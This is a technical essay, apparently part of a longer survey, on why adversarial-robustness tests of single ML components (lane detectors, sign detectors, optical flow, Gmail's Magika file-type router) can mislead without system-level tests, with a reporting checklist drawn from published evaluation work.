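A lane detector finds the painted lines that a car uses to stay in its lane. The standard accuracy score is the share of points on a line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) checked whether this score predicts how well a car steers.

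One study used 100 one-second clips of real driving to simulate a car that steered by the detected lane lines. It recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in each clip, then repeated the test with an adversarial patch on the road, 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long.

| Lane detector | Clean video: accuracy / deviation | Attacked video: accuracy / deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% / 0.21 m | 68% / 0.48 m |
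| UltraFast | 92% / 0.18 m | 60% / 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% / 0.20 m | 59% / 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% / 0.21 m | 51% / 0.72 m |

Under attack, SCNN was the most accurate detector, but PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the centre. Within each detector's 100 clips, the correlation between accuracy and deviation ranged from −0.27 to 0.08, so accuracy was a poor predictor of which attacks would push the car off course.

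The accuracy score measures the share of points placed correctly, not the shape of the error. A detector that places a whole line 25 pixels too far to the left has 0% accuracy, but the line still runs parallel to the road, so the car drives straight and slightly off centre. Another detector has 70% accuracy but bends the nearest part of the line sharply to the right, so the car may leave the lane.

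On clean video, the correlations between accuracy and deviation ranged from −0.57 to −0.65. Deviation is an error, so higher accuracy went with better steering. Sato and Chen instead take the negative correlations as evidence that better accuracy may have made driving worse. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the usual score is a reasonable guide to driving on clean video but a poor one under attack.

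They also propose a replacement that scores one frame at a time. It calculates where the detected lines would steer the car, assumes perfect detection from then on, and records the greatest deviation over the next few frames. Under attack, this score correlated with the full simulation at 0.93 or higher for all four detectors. Some of that agreement arises because both calculations use the same model of the car and its steering. Even so, the result suggests that a component test can predict the system's behaviour if its measure of error reflects what the next stage does with the output.

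### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* and the stop-sign study used research software. The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from top-selling brands.

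The experiment applied three published attacks to stop signs and speed limit signs, with each attack optimised on two publicly available detectors. It included three runs of each of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The component tests predicted neither the attacks' average success rate on the cars nor their ranking. Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against detectors other than the ones used to make the attacks. The two successful combinations did, however, hide the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of them used RP2, whose original paper reported a rate of only 18.9%. FTE, which had the highest reported rate (89.8%), fooled none of the four cars.

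To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the hidden sign. These cars had stored the sign's type and location until they passed it.

This storage affects two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Suppose a car has m separate chances to register a sign, and an attack fools the detector on each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, but to make the car register a false sign, it needs to succeed only once:

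$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{create}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of creating one is about 97%. A component test would score both attacks at 50%.

The formulas treat the detector's chances to see the sign as independent, which may make hiding attacks look too weak. If a pattern either fools a particular detector throughout the approach or never does, the probability of hiding the sign is close to x, however many chances the detector gets. Every combination in the road tests gave the same result in all three runs, which fits this possibility, but three runs are too few to settle it.

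Storage can't explain all the failed attacks either. The one car that didn't store signs resisted every attack, and the car that both attacks fooled did store them. The low test speed may have mattered too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the test cars had far longer to detect each sign.

Wang and colleagues say that component measures still matter. They can't see inside the commercial systems, so they need research detectors to study why an attack works.

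### A small component that decides where files go

A stage can also matter far more than its own output suggests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies the part of Gmail that scans attachments for malware. Thorough scanning takes a lot of computation, so a model called Magika helps identify each file's type, and the system sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type.

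An attacker can get malicious files past a system without making any of its scanners worse, by causing the router to mistake one file type for another and choose the wrong scanner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right scanner catches 99% of malicious files and the wrong one catches 5%. If the router sends 99% of malicious files to the right scanner, the system catches about 98% of them. If an attacker can misroute 90% of them, the system catches only 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 14%.

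Nasr and colleagues found that changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Google's permission, they also got one malicious file through Gmail to their own account. Gmail has other checks besides Magika, so this attack works only under certain conditions.

Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence, which Google put into use. With the defence, an attacker with large resources but no access to the deployed model's parameters succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. This success rate is for the router alone. They didn't measure what share of malicious files would get through Gmail before or after Google added the defence.

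Testing the scanners would not have revealed this weakness, and neither would testing Magika on ordinary files, where it is about 99% accurate. Attacking Magika alone did reveal it, but understanding why it matters requires knowledge of the whole system.

### Why developers still need component tests

Those who favour component tests can accept all this evidence and still object to relying on system tests, partly because developers reuse components. Google uses Magika in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing, and an attack that fails against Gmail's scanners might succeed against another service's.

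Developers also replace later stages of the pipeline. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations at 35 mph when the car braked at 6 m/s². With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the same attack on the same detector caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker's settings and 50% with another's. A team that relied on the first result would have had no warning that changing the brakes could make the detector's weakness dangerous.

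Updating a model can also cause problems elsewhere in the pipeline. Evtimov and colleagues describe pipelines in which engineers can't quickly replace a flawed model because later code expects its outputs to follow a particular distribution. They recommend leaving the main model unchanged and adding separate defences that engineers can update faster. Each new defence then needs its own test.

A system test also doesn't show which part of the system provided the protection. In Wang and colleagues' road tests, 28 combinations failed, and the cause could have been the detector, the stored signs, the slow approach or something else inside the car. A manufacturer who wanted to keep that protection in the next model wouldn't know what to preserve. Anand and colleagues' test of LGS and ILP had the same problem.

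These arguments justify testing the component, but not with whatever score is customary. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the harm a system must avoid and derives a requirement for each component. Suppose a car runs a stop sign only if its camera and its digital map both miss the sign, and the acceptable risk is one in a million. If the map misses one sign in 100 and the two fail independently, the camera can miss at most one in 10,000.

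Dong and colleagues also weight a component's failures by how often each kind of input occurs in use. This weighting would have corrected much of the distance problem in the stop-sign tests, but it is less suited to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for the rare inputs on which a component fails. An attacker may also cause both failures at once, as with Gürel and colleagues' auxiliary models.

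### How to read the two results together

A component test supports a claim about one component under the attacks and error measure the testers used, whereas a system test supports a claim about harm, but only for the arrangement of parts tested. In the table, "passes" means that the component or system met the limit its testers set.

| Component | System | What the results support | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
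| Passes | Passes | Both withstood these attacks in this arrangement. A stronger attack could still change either result. | An attack called SIB made the Faster R-CNN detector miss the stop sign in only 5.2% of frames, and the simulated car always stopped. |
| Fails | Passes | Something else in the system prevented the harm. The component may be unsafe elsewhere, or after a later stage changes. | An attack erased a car from the detector's output for fewer than 60 frames, and the tracker usually kept following it. |
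| Passes | Fails | The component's score leaves out an error that matters to the next stage, or the fault lies in another stage or in the code between them. | A detector that was wrong in only three frames, 5% of a two-second stretch, made the tracker lose a car almost every time. |
| Fails | Fails | The component is a likely cause. Repairing it and repeating the system test would show whether it was the only one. | Magika misidentified an altered malicious file, and Gmail delivered it. |

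## What should a report on a component defence contain?

A reader can tell these four outcomes apart only if the report gives results for both the component and the system, and describes the attacks in enough detail to show that they were strong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist for testing defences. Each item would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations that were later shown to be wrong. The checklist is designed for whole models, mostly image classifiers, so some items need adapting for a single component.

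### The attacker and the defended part

Carlini and colleagues want the threat model to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the developer's claim. Nobody can refute "LGS protects optical flow from patches" until the report specifies how large the patches are, what the attacker knows and how much change in the flow counts as a failure. For a component, the threat model also has to specify the stage the attacker can reach and the output they want to corrupt.

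The attacker should know how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let developers keep a small secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. A random frame order drawn for each new video meets both conditions. The threshold in LGS would be a poor secret, because an attacker could find it by submitting patches of increasing contrast and noting when the output changes.

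The vanilla attack, which ignores the defence, is worth including in a component report because it sets a minimum that any defence-aware attack should reach. With RAFT, the vanilla attack was also enough to show that LGS was harmful. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, which goes slightly too far for a component report.

Scheurer and colleagues ask anyone who defends one part of a larger method to report the quality of that part and its robustness under an attack that accounts for the defence, and to evaluate the full method as well as the part. They stress quality because, in models that predict a value for every pixel, a subtle change to the input can alter the output over a large area.

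The quality score also helps a user decide whether the defence is worth its cost. On clean frames, LGS adds 1.28 pixels to FlowNetC's error. On attacked frames it removes about 50 pixels, from 84.48 to 34.41. If a share p of frames contains a patch, LGS lowers the average error only when

$$50.07\,p > 1.28\,(1-p)$$

which requires p to be above about 2.5%. With RAFT, no value of p makes LGS worthwhile, since it raises the error on both clean and attacked frames. A user who fears a rare disaster more than everyday inaccuracy would give attacked frames extra weight, which lowers FlowNetC's threshold but doesn't rescue RAFT.

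A detector that rejects suspicious inputs needs a ROC curve instead of a single score, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the rate of false alarms as the alarm threshold changes. For SADL, the patch detector for flow networks, it would show how many attacks the detector catches at a false alarm rate a driver could tolerate.

Finally, the developers should release their code and the exact trained model. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined the ICLR defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. A released model also shows which version the developers tested, which matters for a network like RAFT, whose published errors differ widely.

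### Catching an attack that has failed

If an attack does little damage, either the component is robust or the attack is weak. Several cheap checks help to separate the two.

One check is to increase the attack budget, which should never reduce the damage. But in Ranjan and colleagues' tests, SpyNet's end-point error (EPE) fell from 21.22 to 21.00 pixels when the patch grew from 2.1% to 4.8% of the image, and Back2Future's fell from 18.73 to 18.43. These drops may be harmless, because they are small and the patches aimed to reverse the direction of the flow, not to maximise EPE, but a report should still explain them.

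An unlimited attack on a classifier should always succeed, because the attacker can swap in a picture of something else. Optical flow has no label to flip, so an evaluator needs another standard. An attacker with complete control can replace the second frame with a copy of the first. Nothing then moves, so an accurate estimator returns zero flow everywhere. If the clean flow vectors have an average length of 8 pixels, this substitution changes the output by 8 pixels on average, and an unlimited attack that achieves less isn't working. This check needs an attack on the whole image, because Scheurer and colleagues' robustness value excludes the patch's own area and would have no pixels left to measure if the patch filled the frame.

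Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per input, and transferring attacks from a similar model. If either fools the defended model where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack has missed a working adversarial input. The hand-drawn checkerboard revealed a similar weakness in the attack on ILP-defended RAFT, where it slightly outdid the optimised patch. But random trials can't replace an optimised attack. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

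To check that an attack has run for long enough, an evaluator can double the number of steps. If the longer attack does more damage, the original was too short. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so testing a defence only against a short attack is unjustified.

A report should also combine results from several attacks by taking the worst result for each input. Suppose patch A changes the estimated optical flow by 1 pixel on one clip and 4 on another, while patch B changes it by 5 and 2. The patches average 2.5 and 3.5, but the worst cases average 4.5. The worst-case average suits an attacker who designs a new attack for each video. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a wall has to use the same patch for everything that passes, so patch B's average of 3.5 is the fairer figure for that threat.

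Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into six automatic warnings.

| What went wrong | Warning sign | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | Tiny changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random draws |
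| The software discards a success | An earlier step fooled the model but the last step didn't | Keep the best result |
| The attack stopped too early | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Change the number or size of steps |
| The attack ignored part of the defence | The result fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include the whole defence |
| The attack got stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

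The fourth warning is based on the improvement in the loss over the last ten steps, divided by the loss's full range during the attack. Suppose the best loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 overall, and from 0.53 to 0.50 in the last ten steps. The ratio is 0.03/1.5, or 2%, which exceeds the warning's 1% limit, so the attack should continue.

Pintor and colleagues found the third failure in the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. The libraries' versions of PGD returned the result of the last step even when an earlier step had succeeded.

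They tried the warnings on seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. The original evaluations reported 32% to 95% accuracy under attack, which fell to between 0% and 9% after the repairs. No warning appeared for two other models whose evaluations were already sound.

Pintor and colleagues then ran automated attacks on six more recent defences. All six triggered the "got stuck" warning, and they call the defences' evaluations unreliable. The warning is a fair reason to re-examine a defence, but it doesn't measure how far the score is inflated, and they didn't build the stronger attacks needed to find out. They also point out that the absence of warnings doesn't prove a defence works, because the indicators cover only known kinds of failure.

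The first indicator would need changing for LGS. It appears only when the entire gradient is zero, but LGS removes the gradient only for the pixels it blackens. Scheurer and colleagues' smoothness penalty also keeps the total gradient nonzero. An evaluator could instead record the share of patch pixels that receive no gradient from the flow. The fifth indicator applies unchanged and would have flagged the vanilla patch on FlowNetC, which did great damage without a filter and little with LGS.

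### Planting a weakness

All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack more directly by planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the attack finds it.

For a given image, the evaluator makes many copies with small changes well inside the attack budget, and at least one with a change exactly at the limit. They run all the copies through every layer of the defended network except the last, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly, leaving the other layers unchanged. Each copy at the limit is now a guaranteed adversarial example, since the new classifier gives it a different label from the original image.

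The evaluator then runs the original attack on this altered network. Zimmermann and colleagues require it to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes do nearly as well, the planted examples are too easy to find and the test provides little information about the attack. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random changes still do much worse.

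The test showed that the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences were too weak. In one case, the attack found the planted example for only 4% of images because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. The corrected attack also cut the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

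Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, random changes succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

With RAFT and LGS, too, the LGS-aware patch made the estimated flow more accurate. A planted weakness wouldn't reveal this problem, so a component report should also give the error under attack, measured against the true flow, wherever the true flow is available.

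Defences that reject inputs need a second, inverted test. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the ordinary test because the detector rarely reacts to the altered network. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also plant examples that the detector rejects and require the attack to find them. An attack should pass both tests only if it takes account of the detector.

The test assumes a classifier with a simple last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of other designs to build their own versions. For optical flow, an evaluator could start by switching the filter off, since Carlini and colleagues advise checking that an attack works without the defence. The LGS-aware patch moved FlowNetC's flow by 50.46 pixels without LGS and 23.36 with it, so the patch is clearly harmful and the filter stops about half of its effect.

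On undefended RAFT, the corresponding patch moved the flow by only 0.25 pixels. This doesn't show that the attack works, because a broken attack would have a similarly small effect on a network this robust. It would be more informative to test the attack on a deliberately weakened RAFT, such as the version with FlowNetC's early layers, which even a hand-drawn striped patch could disrupt. If an optimised patch hardly disturbed that network, the attack would be at fault.

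An evaluator could test the filter and the attack together by choosing a patch that LGS leaves unchanged and retraining RAFT's last layers to return badly wrong flow whenever that patch appears. This would guarantee that at least one harmful patch gets past the filter, so a competent LGS-aware attack should find it or another that does as much damage.

### A reporting template

The table below lists the minimum results to report for one component, one defence and one later stage. The flow figures are errors against the true flow on clean video and robustness values under attack. The filled cells come from Scheurer and colleagues' tests on KITTI.

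| System and measure | Clean video | Vanilla attack | Defence-aware attack on the flow | Defence-aware attack on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, flow (pixels) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Not measured |
| RAFT, correct final labels | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| RAFT with LGS, flow (pixels) | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.46 | Not measured |
| RAFT with LGS, correct final labels | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

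Ten of the 16 cells are empty. Scheurer and colleagues couldn't have filled them from the same video, because KITTI consists of driving scenes with no actions to label. Results from other studies can't fill them either, since Zhang and colleagues used RAFT on clips without known flow, and Anand and colleagues saw their improvement with FlowNetC.

The fairest comparison reads the table diagonally, matching each network with the patch an attacker would use against it. A patch designed to get past LGS does less damage to RAFT without LGS, so comparing the networks down the third column of figures would make the undefended one look too robust. An attacker facing undefended RAFT would use the vanilla patch, so the relevant comparison is 0.33 against 1.46 pixels.

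The last column needs a flow measurement as well as a label count, because together they show whether the filter or the classifier failed. Zhang and colleagues' BPDA test lacks the flow measurement.

The template should also include results for several component models, because a team that tested only FlowNetC would have recommended LGS against patches, whereas testing only RAFT would have led it to reject LGS.

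### Measuring how the next stage responds

Even a full table doesn't show how much of a change in accuracy came through the flow. To work that out, the evaluator needs the classifier's sensitivity, the slope s′ in the earlier formula. Scheurer and colleagues name the problem but give no method for measuring this sensitivity. A simple method is to add errors of a known size to the classifier's flow input, without running an attack.

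The errors should resemble those that an attack causes, since their position matters as well as their size. If f is the clean flow and f̃ the attacked flow, the evaluator can blend them:

$$f_\lambda = f + \lambda\,(\tilde{f} - f), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

At λ = 0 the classifier receives the clean flow, and at λ = 1 it receives the attacked flow. The EPE between the blend and the clean flow grows in proportion to λ, so if the attack moves the flow by 4 pixels, λ = 0.5 gives an error of 2. For comparison, the evaluator can scatter errors of the same average size at random. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

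| Error in the flow (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, errors scattered at random | 87% | 86% | 85% | 80% |
| Correct labels, errors shaped like the attack's | 87% | 80% | 62% | 30% |

Suppose a filter cuts the error under attack from 4 pixels to 2. According to the second row, accuracy should rise from 30% to 62%. If accuracy in the system test rises to 80% instead, something besides the average flow error has improved. The filter may have cleaned the frames for the appearance stream too, which the evaluator can check by filtering only the frames that go to the flow estimator. Or the remaining errors may lie in places that don't affect the classifier's output, which the evaluator can test by blending towards the defended network's output under attack.

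This measurement applies to only one classifier, so it has to be repeated when developers replace that classifier. The flow results, however, remain valid as long as the estimator, the filter and the attacks stay the same.

### What NIST and the UK institute require

Neither NIST's taxonomy nor the UK institute's principles require developers to test layers both separately and together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy, describes its guidance as voluntary. It classifies attacks and outlines the limits of common defences, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It also recognises that the harm from an attack can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model, which is an argument for examining both.

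The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* addresses the different problem of evaluating the technical measures that stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of advanced AI systems. It proposes five principles, arranged as a step-by-step plan.

Such measures can also form layers, and a combined score can hide the same kind of weakness. Suppose one system's filter lets through 10% of harmful requests and its model answers a tenth of those, while another system's filter lets through 1% and its model answers all of them. Both systems answer 1% of harmful requests. If someone bypasses the filters, the first system will answer about 10% and the second 100%, assuming the models treat the newly admitted requests like the others. A customer needs results from each layer to tell which system is on offer.

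### Costs and objections

The most serious practical obstacle is that nobody has recorded the true flow for ordinary sports or household clips. A team can still report the robustness value on these clips. To measure quality, it can use driving or computer-rendered scenes with known flow, though the filter may behave differently on them.

An evaluator could also use Ilic and colleagues' noise videos to measure flow error and label accuracy on the same clip, since each video has both an action label and a motion that the researchers chose. But the noise is full of sharp contrasts, which LGS and ILP treat as signs of a patch, so these videos would probably exaggerate the damage the filters do.

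For some components, the usual error measure isn't the right one, as Sevilla-Lara and colleagues' results suggest for EPE in action recognition. If a developer intends to use the flow only for action recognition, its closeness to the true motion matters less, and the robustness value and the classifier's sensitivity matter more.

Outsiders often can't measure components. Only the manufacturers could have filled in the component rows for the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

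Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. Training three kinds of patch for seven flow networks, with ten settings and four random starts for each attack, takes 840 runs on one dataset. Attacking the final label as well would add more runs, and every new classifier would need its own.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences fail some items. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each carefully adapted to the defence, to a long table of near-identical ones.

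A team with little computing time should therefore start by measuring the component's performance on clean video, which requires no attack. For RAFT on KITTI, those measurements alone would have been enough to reveal the harm that LGS does.
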